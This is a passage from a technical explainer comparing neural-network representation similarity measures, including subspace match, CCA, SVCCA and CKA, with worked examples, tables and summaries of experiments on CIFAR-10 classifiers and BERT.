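If hidden layers can differ without affecting the output, what would lead two networks to the same hidden layer? Braun and colleagues answer this for networks with one hidden layer and no ReLU. These networks compute W₂W₁x from an input x, where W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ holds the weights out of it.

A direction in the training inputs is relevant if it affects the target outputs and irrelevant if it doesn't. To reach the lowest training error, the hidden layer must carry the signals along all the relevant directions, but it can mix them in any way that W₂ can undo. It can also carry signals along irrelevant directions, as long as W₂ ignores them or makes them cancel out.

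Mixing the relevant signals leaves the layer's span unchanged, so only the irrelevant signals can give two such layers different spans. In the example above, the relevant signal is the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Each hidden layer also carries a signal that doesn't affect the output, 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃ in network A and 2x₂ − x₁ − x₃ in network B.

Braun and colleagues call a hidden layer's representation task-specific if the training data fully determine how similar the layer makes any two inputs, as measured by the dot product of its outputs. They call it task-agnostic if these similarities also depend on which set of optimal weights the network has. In their simulations of networks that computed the same function, a task-agnostic hidden layer predicted a task-specific one well, but the task-specific layer predicted the task-agnostic one poorly because it lacked the other layer's task-irrelevant signals.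 Subspace match requires prediction in both directions, so it would tend to give such a pair a low score.

Braun and colleagues then ask what might favour task-specific representations. Good performance on new data does not favour them, because many different hidden layers achieve it. Neither does robustness to input noise, because this noise passes through the whole network and its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁, which can be the same for many different hidden layers.

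Noise in the weights is different. If we add small random errors N₁ and N₂ to the two sets of weights, the output becomes

(W₂ + N₂)(W₁ + N₁)x = W₂W₁x + N₂W₁x + W₂N₁x + N₂N₁x.

The term N₂W₁x grows with the hidden layer's activity, W₁x. The term W₂N₁x grows with the outgoing weights. The last term doesn't depend on W₁ or W₂. If the errors are independent and average zero, the cross terms vanish from the expected squared error. With the noise levels that Braun and colleagues choose, the expected loss is

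(|W₁X|² + |W₂|²)/2P + a constant,

where X is the table of the P training inputs and |·|² is the sum of the squared entries. An irrelevant signal increases the hidden activity without reducing the error, so the most robust networks don't carry any.

We can apply this to the two networks that add three numbers, leaving out ReLU, which has no effect on e₁, e₂ and e₃. In each network, the squared hidden outputs add up to 3 and the squared outgoing weights to 2, for a total of 5. Rescaling the neurons can reduce this total only to 4.83, but the minimum is 2√3, about 3.46. A network reaches the minimum if, for example, both hidden neurons output 0.54 on all three inputs and have outgoing weights of 0.93. At the minimum, every hidden activation vector is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so any two networks that reach it match exactly.

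The same holds for any training data in this setting. The equations of Braun and colleagues imply that, in the networks most robust to weight noise, the hidden neurons' activation vectors span the same space as the output neurons'. Two such networks therefore have a maximum matching similarity of 1 on the training inputs, even at a tolerance of zero. This is also true of the networks with the smallest total squared weights, although the dot products between their hidden activations for pairs of inputs can differ from those of the noise-robust networks.

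Braun and colleagues also tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits. In one test, they arranged a trained network's hidden outputs for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, much as in their linear example, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

Other tests changed the networks without changing their outputs. One method added nuisance neurons, which have random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Another duplicated neurons and halved their outgoing weights. Both kinds of expanded network lost accuracy faster than the originals when the weights were noisy, but networks with duplicated neurons were less sensitive than those with nuisance neurons because some of the noise averaged out.

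Duplicate neurons wouldn't lower the subspace match, because a copy lies in the span of the original, but nuisance neurons could. Suppose we take two copies of a network and double the size of the compared layer in each by adding nuisance neurons. If none of the new neurons can be reproduced from the other network's neurons, the similarity is 0.5, even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

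Braun and colleagues analyze which solutions are available, but not which ones training reaches. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) addresses this for linear networks of any depth trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. Ziyin and Chuang approximate its effect by adding a penalty on the squared gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the weights. This penalty also grows with hidden activity. Among the solutions with the lowest loss, those with the smallest penalty all have the same hidden representation up to rotation and scaling. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network's remaining errors are independent of the input.

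Ziyin and Chuang stress that most solutions with the lowest loss don't have this property, because reversibly mixing a layer's neurons changes the dot products between inputs. But this mixing leaves the span unchanged, so it wouldn't reduce the subspace match of the whole layer. The solutions they say training selects would match exactly at every hidden layer.

Wang and colleagues found almost the opposite in deep convolutional classifiers, where the similarity was close to zero at most layers. The linear theory may not carry over because, in a linear network, the hidden-layer signals that the output depends on are weighted sums of the outputs. In a deep ReLU network, later layers transform a middle layer's signals non-linearly, so equal outputs don't determine those signals.

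## How the score depends on the choice of neurons, the tolerance and the number of inputs

The low scores that Wang and colleagues found could also come from how subspace match is calculated. Two layers that carry the same signals can score differently depending on how those signals are spread over neurons, the tolerance and the number of inputs. Some of these factors mostly raise the score, so only the ones that can push it towards zero could explain the low scores.

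### Mixing neurons without changing the span

Suppose layer A's two neurons have activation vectors e₁ and e₂, and layer B's two neurons have e₁ and e₃, where eᵢ is again 1 on input i and 0 on every other input. At a tolerance of zero, the two neurons with e₁ match and the other two don't, so the score is 1/2.

If A's neurons are instead e₁ + e₂ and e₁ + 2e₂, they still span the same plane, since subtracting the first from the second gives e₂, and subtracting e₂ from the first gives e₁. A's next layer can therefore receive the same signals as before. But the new neurons are at distances of 0.707 and 0.894 from B's span, so at any tolerance below 0.707 Algorithm 1 deletes both. It then deletes both of B's neurons because A has none left, and the score is now 0.

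The score depends on the individual neurons as well as the spans of the two layers, because it counts neurons, and many different sets of neurons can have the same span. Suppose each layer has n neurons with linearly independent activation vectors, and the two spans share k dimensions, where k is less than n. An exactly matched neuron's activation vector must lie in the shared subspace, so the exact score is at most k/n. Depending on which neurons span the two layers, it can be any multiple of 1/n from 0 to k/n. A high exact score therefore shows that the spans overlap, but they can also overlap when the score is low.

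With a tolerance above zero, mixing can also raise the score. Suppose two layers, A and B, each have 512 neurons. Their spans share some directions, and the remaining directions in A are orthogonal to those in B. In one case, each shared direction has its own neuron in both networks. In the other, the neurons of each layer are orthogonal to one another, have equal lengths, and point in random directions within the layer's span. At a tolerance of 0.5, the scores are roughly as follows.

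| Share of directions in common | Score if each shared direction has its own neuron | Score if the neurons are random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1 |

In the mixed layers, the share of each neuron's squared length that lies in the other layer's span is about equal to the proportion of directions the two layers have in common. A tolerance of 0.5 requires a share of at least 75%, so either almost all of the neurons pass or almost all fail. The score can therefore be zero even when 70% of a typical neuron's squared length lies in the other layer's span.

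### The survey's claim of invariance

Klabunde and colleagues say the opposite in their survey, that subspace match is invariant to invertible linear transformations "since such transformations do not alter the subspaces". They call a measure invariant to a group of transformations if applying any of them to either layer leaves the score the same, for every pair of layers. Their overview of measures lists subspace match as invariant to invertible linear transformations and to rotations, but not to constant shifts.

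Their reason holds for the span of the whole layer, but not for the spans of groups of neurons, which a match compares. Those spans change when we mix a matched neuron with an unmatched one, even by a rotation. For example, rotating A's original pair by 45° gives multiples of e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. Both are at a distance of 0.707 from B's span, so the exact score falls from 1/2 to 0.

The claim does hold if the two whole layers form an exact match, because any reversible mixing then leaves their spans equal and the score at 1. More generally, such mixing among the neurons of an exact maximum match never changes the exact score.

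When whole layers match only approximately, the score can change even if we replace a layer's neurons with others that have the same span. In an earlier example, A had neurons (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), B had one neuron, (20, 1, 1), and all three matched at a tolerance of 0.1. If we replace A's second neuron with the first minus the second, (0, 1, −1), A's span stays the same. But the new neuron is at right angles to B's, so it doesn't match, and the score falls from 1 to 2/3.

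Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the score. Neither does rescaling them, even by a different factor for each neuron, because the tolerance is relative to each neuron's length.

### Why the choice of neurons may matter

The score's dependence on the choice of neurons is a flaw if we want to know what information the next layer could receive, which was the original reason for comparing spans. But it can also be defended, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and a layer's neurons are therefore not an arbitrary set of directions.

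Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, make this precise. They ask which reversible mixings of a layer's totals before an activation function such as ReLU have the same effect as some reversible mixing of its outputs. In symbols, for an activation function σ, they look for the invertible matrices M for which another invertible matrix N satisfies

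σ(Mt) = Nσ(t) for every list of totals t.

If such an N exists, the next layer can undo the change by applying the reverse of N to its weights.

For ReLU, the only such mixings reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number. Adding two neurons together doesn't work. If their totals are 1 and −1, they output 1 and 0, and a neuron that receives the sum of the totals outputs 0. If their totals are 1 and 0, they again output 1 and 0, but the neuron that receives the sum outputs 1. No later mixing can therefore recover that neuron's output from the two separate outputs. Multiplying by a negative number fails too, because ReLU turns negative totals into 0, and the sign change would have kept those totals.

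The allowed mixings depend on the activation function. Every reversible mixing is allowed without one, but only reordering is allowed with the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Relative Representations* (2024) similarly states that for ReLU, sigmoid and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), every allowed mixing only reorders and rescales individual neurons.

Godfrey and colleagues also prove that if a finite set of directions stays the same, as a set, under every reordering and rescaling of neurons that ReLU's symmetries allow, then each direction in it belongs to a single neuron, up to sign. A direction that combines two neurons can't be in the set, because rescaling one of them by different amounts turns it into infinitely many other directions.

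Researchers tested the theory on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They mixed the inputs to ReLU at one layer, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy fell much less when the mixing only reordered and rescaled the neurons than when it was a random rotation.

Godfrey and colleagues also counted how many directions in a layer correspond to concepts that people recognise. Earlier research had found that individual neurons correspond to such concepts more often than random combinations of neurons do. But when Godfrey and colleagues rotated the directions in networks without an activation function at the layer's output, the count did not fall. Individual neurons may therefore be good units for interpretation only where the activation function distinguishes them from other directions.

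Wang and colleagues mostly used outputs after ReLU, so the argument applies to their layers. The argument also weakens the objection based on the mixing example. The next layer can undo any reversible mixing of ReLU outputs, but the layer that produced them usually can't produce the mixture, because it applies ReLU to weighted sums of its inputs and a mixture of ReLU outputs usually can't be written that way. Sharing an architecture is therefore no reason to expect two networks to differ by an arbitrary mixing of their outputs.

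Some measures depend on individual neurons by design. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) proposes one "that captures single-neuron tuning", meaning what each neuron responds to. It spreads each neuron's weight over the neurons of the other layer to minimise the average squared distance between matched neurons. Klabunde and colleagues note that reordering the neurons doesn't affect the measure, but rotating the layer generally does. It also works for layers of different widths.

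Subspace match falls between these measures and those that depend only on spans. Mixing within a matched group doesn't change the score, but mixing across the group's boundary lowers it. This makes subspace match suitable for testing whether two networks divide their signals into the same groups of neurons. But ReLU's symmetries don't imply that they should, and two layers can carry the same signals while dividing them differently.

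### How one deletion can remove every match

Each neuron either passes or fails, so a tiny change in its distance can switch it from one to the other. One neuron crossing the threshold would by itself change the score of two 512-neuron layers by about 0.001, but deleting a neuron also shrinks the span available to the other network, which can cause further deletions. For the two networks that add three numbers, the score jumped in this way from 0 to 1 at a tolerance of 0.707.

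The effect can spread through a layer of any size. Suppose network A has neurons x₁ to x₅₁₂ and network B has neurons y₁ to y₅₁₂. Each neuron outputs 1 on 100 images and 0 on all the others, and no two neurons in the same network respond to the same image. Each xᵢ shares 86 of its images with yᵢ and the other 14 with yᵢ₋₁, except that x₁ shares its other 14 with y₅₁₂, so the overlaps form a ring.

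The best approximation to xᵢ is 0.86yᵢ + 0.14yᵢ₋₁. It explains 0.86² + 0.14² = 75.9% of the squared length, so the distance is 0.491. The same is true of every neuron in B. At a tolerance of 0.5, all 1,024 neurons match and the score is 1.

If x₁ changes slightly, so that it stops responding to 4 of the 14 images it shares with y₅₁₂ and responds to 4 new images that no other neuron responds to, the share explained falls to 0.86² + 0.10² = 74.96% and the distance rises to 0.5004.

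| Round | Deleted from A | Deleted from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | y₁, y₅₁₂ |
| 2 | x₂, x₅₁₂ | y₂, y₅₁₁ |
| 3 | x₃, x₅₁₁ | y₃, y₅₁₀ |
| … | … | … |

Deleting x₁ removes the main partner of y₁ and the minor partner of its neighbour in the ring, y₅₁₂. Both neurons then fail, even y₅₁₂, whose distance rises to 0.510. Deleting them removes partners of x₂ and x₅₁₂, and the deletions continue around the ring in both directions. After 257 rounds no neurons remain, and the score is 0 because one neuron changed its response to 8 of about 51,000 images. Raising the tolerance to 0.501 would bring the score back to 1.

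Other summaries of the same distances barely change. If we test every neuron once against the other network's whole layer, without deleting any, 1,022 of the 1,024 pass. The average share of squared length explained falls by less than 0.01 percentage points. By either summary, the layers would still look almost as similar as before, although neither guarantees that the neurons that pass form a match.

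The stability condition of Wang and colleagues would exclude this example, but it can't hold at a tolerance of 0.5. We can't tell from their experiments how often such cascades happen in trained networks. The scores varied little between pairs of networks, so it probably wasn't the case that some pairs were close to a jump and others were past it. But the scores would also have varied little if a cascade had emptied the match in every pair.

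Wang and colleagues plot the score at several tolerances, which is better than choosing one. Plotting the number of neurons that pass the first test beside it would show how much of the low similarity comes from cascades of removals. If most neurons passed the first test but few remained at the end, the final score would greatly understate how much the networks' layers share.

### When there are too few inputs

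Too few inputs make unrelated layers look similar. An activation vector with d entries lies in a d-dimensional space. If the other layer's neurons span k of those dimensions, a vector pointing in a random direction has, on average, k/d of its squared length in their span, because no direction is favoured over another. Its expected squared distance from the span, as a fraction of its squared length, is therefore

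1 − k/d.

If a layer has 512 neurons whose activations on 512 inputs are linearly independent, those activations span the whole space. Every vector is then at distance zero from the span, so two such layers match exactly whatever the networks have learned. The students' comparison on 500 images has the same problem.

The table gives the typical distance for larger numbers of inputs.

| Inputs | Typical distance of a random vector from the span of 512 neurons |
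|---|---|
| 512 | 0 |
| 600 | 0.38 |
| 683 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 |

A typical random vector passes at a tolerance of 0.5 when there are about 683 inputs or fewer. The score for two layers of random vectors changes more abruptly than you would guess from the table. With 600 inputs, practically all the vectors pass and the score is 1. With 683, about half of them fail the first test. Deleting them leaves too small a span for the other layer's vectors to match, so the cascade of deletions removes nearly all the vectors.

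Kornblith and colleagues prove a result about layers that are at least as wide as the number of inputs. It applies to any score that stays the same when we apply an invertible linear transformation to the first layer. If two layers X and Y have equal width and both span the whole d-dimensional space, the score is the same for X and Z as for Y and Z, whatever the layer Z is.

This happens because an invertible matrix can turn either layer into the other. X, written as a table with one row per input, has d linearly independent rows. We can add rows to X and Y until both tables are square and invertible. Multiplying the inverse of the enlarged X by the enlarged Y then gives an invertible matrix that carries X onto Y. A score that such transformations don't change is therefore the same for X and Y as for two identical layers.

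The theorem doesn't apply directly to subspace match, which lacks this invariance. But subspace match has the same limitation if both layers span the whole space, because every neuron then lies in the other layer's span and the score is 1.

This matters most when we treat each position in a convolutional layer as a separate neuron. The layer in the earlier example had 16,384 neurons, more than the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional layers have more neurons than there are training images, and they find it unnatural that comparing two networks could require more examples than training them did.

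Wang and colleagues avoid this by counting each channel as one neuron and sampling positions. They don't give the number of images, but with 10,000 images, the distance from a random vector to the span of a 512-neuron layer would be 0.97 of the vector's length, far outside their tolerances.

Real activation vectors, however, are not random directions. If nearly all the variation in both layers lies within the same m dimensions, m replaces d in the formula. Two unrelated layers of 512 neurons could match at a tolerance of 0.5 on 10,000 images if m were only 600.

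### The constant part of ReLU outputs

The positive mean of ReLU outputs also makes unrelated neurons resemble each other. The estimate for the first layer put the constant part at 32% of the squared length, and a short calculation gives this figure. If a neuron's total before ReLU follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s, its outputs have

- a mean of s/√(2π), and
- a mean square of s²/2.

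The closest multiple of the constant vector (1, 1, …, 1) to the activation vector has the mean output in every entry. Its share of the squared length is the squared mean divided by the mean square:

(s²/2π) / (s²/2) = 1/π ≈ 32%.

So almost a third of the squared length comes from a direction that is the same for every such neuron, in any network, whatever it responds to. This shared direction alone doesn't make two neurons match. If they are otherwise unrelated, the cosine of the angle between them is also 1/π, so each is at a distance of 0.95 from the other's span.

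The larger two groups of neurons are, the closer their spans come to sharing the constant vector. If we average the outputs of 512 unrelated neurons, most of their individual variation cancels, and the result differs from a constant vector by only about 7% of its length. The whole layer's span therefore nearly contains the constant vector, so the lack of a bias term in the definition matters less for wide ReLU layers than for small groups.

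When two layers of such neurons are unrelated, each layer explains about 1/π of every neuron in the other through the constant, plus k/d of the rest by chance. The table shows the largest number of inputs at which a typical neuron passes, for 512 neurons per layer.

| Tolerance | Random vectors | Uncentred ReLU outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 563 | 590 |
| 0.5 | 683 | 808 |
| 0.7 | 1,004 | 1,821 |

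The constant part is larger if the totals are mostly positive. If their mean is one standard deviation above zero, the constant part makes up 61% of the squared length, and at 1.65 standard deviations, just over 75%. Unrelated layers that are wide enough then match at a tolerance of 0.5 on any number of inputs. If the mean is one standard deviation below zero, so that the neuron usually outputs zero, the constant part makes up 9%.

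Centring the activation vectors removes this effect. It does not remove the effect of having too few inputs, which is a matter of dimension.

Both effects raise the score, so they are a reason to distrust high scores, including those near the input and output. They can't explain why the score was close to zero in the middle layers, but mixed neurons and cascades might.

### What a proper null comparison would need

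A reviewer asked Wang and colleagues for a null hypothesis, which would show how similar two layers look without any real correspondence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes a way to construct one for any similarity score. The method leaves one layer's outputs unchanged and shuffles the order of the inputs in the other's, using the same shuffle for all its neurons. Each layer keeps its width, the distribution of its outputs and the relations between its neurons, but matching entries in the two layers no longer refer to the same image.

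We then compute the score again, repeat this for K different shuffles, and compare the results with the observed score. The proportion of scores at least as high as the observed one, counting the observed score itself, is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one) / (K + 1).

With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/200, or 0.005. To set a threshold at the 5% level, we sort the 200 scores, including the observed one, from lowest to highest and take the 190th. Gröger and colleagues set scores at or below the threshold to zero and rescale the rest so that the highest possible score is still 1.

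This calibration can change conclusions. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks represent data more and more alike as they grow, even when some process images and others text. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration removed much of the apparent trend in scores that compare whole layers, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same calibration.

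They also warn that searching for the most similar pair of layers can make deeper networks look more similar merely because they offer more pairs, since the highest of many chance scores tends to exceed a single one. Repeating the whole search for every shuffle corrects for this. Wang and colleagues compared only corresponding layers, so they didn't have this problem. But if we choose a tolerance after seeing the scores, we should likewise make that choice again for each shuffle.

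For subspace match, we would run Algorithm 1 on each shuffled pair at the same tolerance. In a convolutional layer, it would be better to shuffle whole images and keep the positions within each image fixed, because outputs from different positions in one image are related. The shuffled scores would include the effects of width, the number of inputs and the constant part of ReLU outputs.

Shuffling would not account for similarity that comes from the images themselves. Two untrained networks can match because both respond to the same strong patterns of light and dark, and shuffling destroys this similarity along with any that was learned. We therefore also need pairs of untrained networks, which Wang and colleagues included, compared on the same images and at the same tolerances as the trained pairs. The increase in score from untrained to trained pairs would be better evidence of shared learning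 than the increase from shuffled to trained pairs.

We can't determine from either comparison whether there is a large overlap despite a low score. A score of zero is no higher than chance, but the neurons may still have most of their squared length in the other network's span. To find out, we need a measure that doesn't change when we mix the neurons.

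## What canonical correlation and kernel alignment report for hidden layers

Rotating a layer's neurons can reduce its subspace match from high to zero, but it doesn't change scores from canonical correlation analysis (CCA) or centered kernel alignment (CKA). CCA compares the same spans as subspace match but counts partial overlap between them. CKA also gives more weight to the directions in which a layer varies most. Measured by CKA, hidden layers of networks trained from different seeds correspond clearly, although Wang and colleagues found almost no subspace match between them.

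### Partial credit for each direction

CCA finds the direction in A's span and the direction in B's span with the highest correlation, ρ₁. It then finds the best-correlated pair at right angles to the first, with correlation ρ₂, and continues until it has used up the smaller span. If that span has p dimensions, the mean squared correlation is

R²_CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_p²) / p.

Each ρ² is the share of a direction's squared length that lies in the other span, so the score is the average share over the smaller span. Computing it doesn't require choosing a tolerance.

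In the earlier pair of networks that add three numbers, A's hidden neurons have the activation vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and B's have (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Without centring, CCA proceeds as follows:

- Adding the two neurons gives (1, 1, 1) in both networks, so ρ₁ = 1.
- The direction at right angles to this is (2, −1, −1) in A and (−1, 2, −1) in B. The cosine between them is −0.5, and we can flip either one, so ρ₂ = 0.5.

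CCA assigns 1 to the signal that both networks output and 0.25 to the signal that neither uses, so the score is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The subspace match is 0 at any tolerance below 0.707.

CCA normally centres the activation vectors. On these three inputs, centring removes the constant vector (1, 1, 1) and lowers the score to 0.25. On many random inputs, each with three independent values of equal variance, the sum of these values varies, so the centred score is 0.625 again.

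Mixing a layer's neurons does not change the result of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), because CCA uses only the spans of their activations. When two layers share 70% of their directions and the rest are at right angles, R²_CCA is 0.7 however the signals are spread over neurons. The subspace match at a tolerance of 0.5 was either 0.7 or 0, depending on how the signals were spread.

### Attempts to discount weak directions

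CCA gives a direction along which the activations barely vary the same weight as one that accounts for most of the layer's variance. Raghu and colleagues regarded many of the weak directions as noise, so their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first keeps only the directions of largest variance that together account for 99% of the total. It then applies CCA to those directions and averages the correlations.

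In one illustration of SVCCA, two small networks were trained from different seeds to compute four simple functions of one number. The most active neurons in their last hidden layers looked quite different, but the leading SVCCA directions were almost identical, apart from their signs.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argued that a plain average of the correlations still underestimates similarity, because networks don't rely on all of a layer's dimensions. When they compared a layer during training with its final state, many of the correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had settled. The 100 directions that stabilised early stayed stable, while the 100 least stable ones kept drifting.

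Their projection-weighted CCA therefore replaces the average with a weighted one. If hᵢ is the i-th canonical direction in A, scaled to length 1, and z₁, z₂, … are the activation vectors of A's neurons, the weight on ρᵢ is

αᵢ = |hᵢ · z₁| + |hᵢ · z₂| + …,

divided by the sum of all the weights. A direction counts for more if it accounts for more of the neurons' activity. The result depends on which network supplies the weights.

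Morcos and colleagues used this measure on groups of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. Some groups learned the true labels and others learned a fixed set of random labels, which they could only memorise. Early layers were equally similar in both kinds of group. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were more similar to one another, though their distances stayed well above zero. The memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the networks trained on true labels.

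Yet the memorising networks gave nearly identical outputs on the training images. This result, from networks trained in the ordinary way, supports Johnson's suggestion that networks can agree in their outputs while their hidden layers differ.

### From neurons to pairs of inputs

CKA starts from pairs of inputs. Take the earlier table H_A, in which each row holds A's hidden outputs for one input, and centre its columns. The dot product of two rows measures how similarly the layer responds to two inputs. Together these dot products form a table with d rows and d columns,

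K_A = H_A H_Aᵀ,

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. K_B is the same table for network B. Each entry refers to the same pair of inputs in both tables, so we can compare them even if the layers have different numbers of neurons. Linear CKA treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

CKA = (K_A · K_B) / (|K_A| |K_B|).

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The kernel used here is the dot product. Another common choice is the RBF kernel, which falls towards zero as the distance between the two inputs' hidden outputs grows.

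Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks, use an identity that leads back to the neurons. K_A · K_B equals the sum of the squared dot products between every neuron in A and every neuron in B, so

CKA = |H_AᵀH_B|² / (|H_AᵀH_A| |H_BᵀH_B|).

For the networks that add three numbers, again without centring, the dot products between A's neurons and B's are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so their squares add up to 3. Each layer compared with itself gives √(1² + 2²) = √5. CKA is therefore 3/(√5 × √5) = 3/5, close to the CCA score of 0.625.

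The two measures can differ much more when variances are unequal. Let u₁, u₂, … be A's principal directions, which are at right angles to one another, have length 1 and are ordered by variance. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be their variances, and let v₁, v₂, … and μ₁, μ₂, … be the same for B. Then

R²_CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²).

Canonical correlation and centered kernel alignment (CKA) add up the same squared cosines between directions in the two layers, but CKA multiplies each squared cosine by the variances of its two directions. If one shared direction has ten times the variance of another in both layers, CKA gives it a hundred times the weight.

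Kornblith and colleagues also describe a family of measures between CCA and CKA, which replaces each variance λ in the CKA formula with λ/(λ + κ). The result is CCA when κ = 0 and the layers have equal dimension, and it approaches CKA as κ grows. They leave open whether another weighting would suit some purposes better.

### How the same two layers can score 0 and 0.98

Suppose two layers of 512 neurons share ten directions exactly, and the other 502 directions in each are at right angles to the other layer's span. All activation vectors have mean zero. The ten shared directions have equal variances, as do the other 502, and every neuron has the same fraction of its squared length in the shared directions. The scores then depend on how much of the total variance lies in the shared directions.

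| Share of variance in the ten shared directions | Subspace match at tolerance 0.5 | R²_CCA | Variance explained by linear regression | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.999 |

CCA is 10/512 in every row because it ignores variance. CKA is high even in the first row, where most of the variance is private, because that variance is divided among 502 weak directions and squaring makes each one negligible. In subspace match, variance matters only within each neuron, and a neuron passes here once its shared part reaches 75%.

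In the middle row, the two networks' ten strongest signals are identical, but half of every neuron's activity has no counterpart in the other network, so a subspace match of 0 and a CKA of 0.98 are both correct descriptions.

Trained networks seem to resemble this example. Kornblith and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds by testing how B's table K_B acts on the principal directions of K_A. The two tables acted similarly on the directions with the largest variance, but this shared subspace had far fewer dimensions than the layer had neurons. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 neurons, the subspace had about ten dimensions, the number of classes. This fits the earlier argument that matching outputs force a classifier's last hidden layers to share at most ten directions.

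The similarity isn't only a matter of class, however. CKA scores calculated separately for the images of each class and then averaged were similar to the scores for all the images together.

### Finding the corresponding layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues designed a test of whether a similarity measure works. They reasoned that if two networks differ only in their random seeds, the fourth layer of the first, for example, should be more similar to the fourth layer of the second than to any of its other layers. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure gave the highest similarity to the corresponding layer. The networks had ten layers, and the test left out the output layer, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

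| Measure | Correct layer identified |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CKA, linear | 99.3% |
| CKA, narrow RBF kernel | 80.6% |
| CKA, wide RBF kernel | 99.3% |

The versions of CCA did little better than guessing, and changing the 99% threshold in SVCCA didn't help. One likely reason is that the layers are large relative to the number of training images. If each position in each channel counts as a neuron, the first layers have 16,384 neurons, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. About a third of the squared length of any unrelated vector would then lie in the span of such a layer by chance, so every layer would tend to look most like the widest ones.

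Results for transformers support this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten English-to-German translation models and compared twelve sublayers of equal width on 75,804 tokens, at four points within each sublayer. CCA with squared correlations found the right sublayer 88% to 95% of the time, and linear CKA 74% to 96%. CCA did better at three of the four points. So the first test doesn't show that CKA is better at comparing layers in general.

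Kornblith and colleagues did not test subspace match. They describe it briefly, note that its largest matches were very small in intermediate layers, and cite Wang and colleagues and the SVCCA paper as earlier work that suggested little similarity there. They present CKA as capturing the intuition that networks trained from different seeds should be similar. Wang and colleagues had questioned that intuition, so a measure's agreement with it can't show that they were wrong.

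The test is evidence that corresponding layers have something particular in common, since a measure could hardly pick the right layer 99.3% of the time otherwise. But the test only requires corresponding layers to be more similar than other pairs, so they could pass while sharing just a few strong directions.

### Changes that CKA misses

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). They tested CKA, projection-weighted CCA and an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.

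A test of specificity compared pairs of BERT language models trained from different seeds. Projection-weighted CCA placed a model's seventh layer further from the other model's seventh layer than from any other layer in its own model. CKA did better, placing it closer to the other model's seventh layer than to the fourth or tenth layer of its own model.

To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal directions of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the weakest, and recorded when the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between models trained from two different seeds. They also trained a linear probe on the remaining directions to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe was right 80% of the time on the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

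| Measure | Directions deleted before the change exceeded the difference between seeds | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA reacts so late because the largest directions dominate its formula, which is also the explanation Ding and colleagues give. In the middle row of the 512-neuron example, deleting all 502 weak directions from one layer removes half its variance, yet CKA between the original layer and what is left is still 0.99. The weak directions in BERT's last layer evidently carried information about sentiment, although a probe can't show that BERT itself uses that information.

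This matters for networks trained from different seeds because they differ most in the weak directions. Ding and colleagues found signs that some of these differences affect performance. They used 100 copies of one BERT model, each of which other researchers had trained further with a different seed to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but on a harder set, where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

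They then compared the other copies with the most accurate one, checking whether those with more distant hidden layers also differed more from it in accuracy on the hard set. The rank correlation was 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA, although they had computed the distances only on ordinary sentences. So some of the sensitivity to seeds that looked like a fault in the first test reflected real differences in behaviour.

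No measure did well in every test. When the seed of the original training also varied, the highest correlation was 0.24. For image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.06. Procrustes had the highest average for language models, but mainly because it was never far behind the best measure.

### Changes that CKA exaggerates

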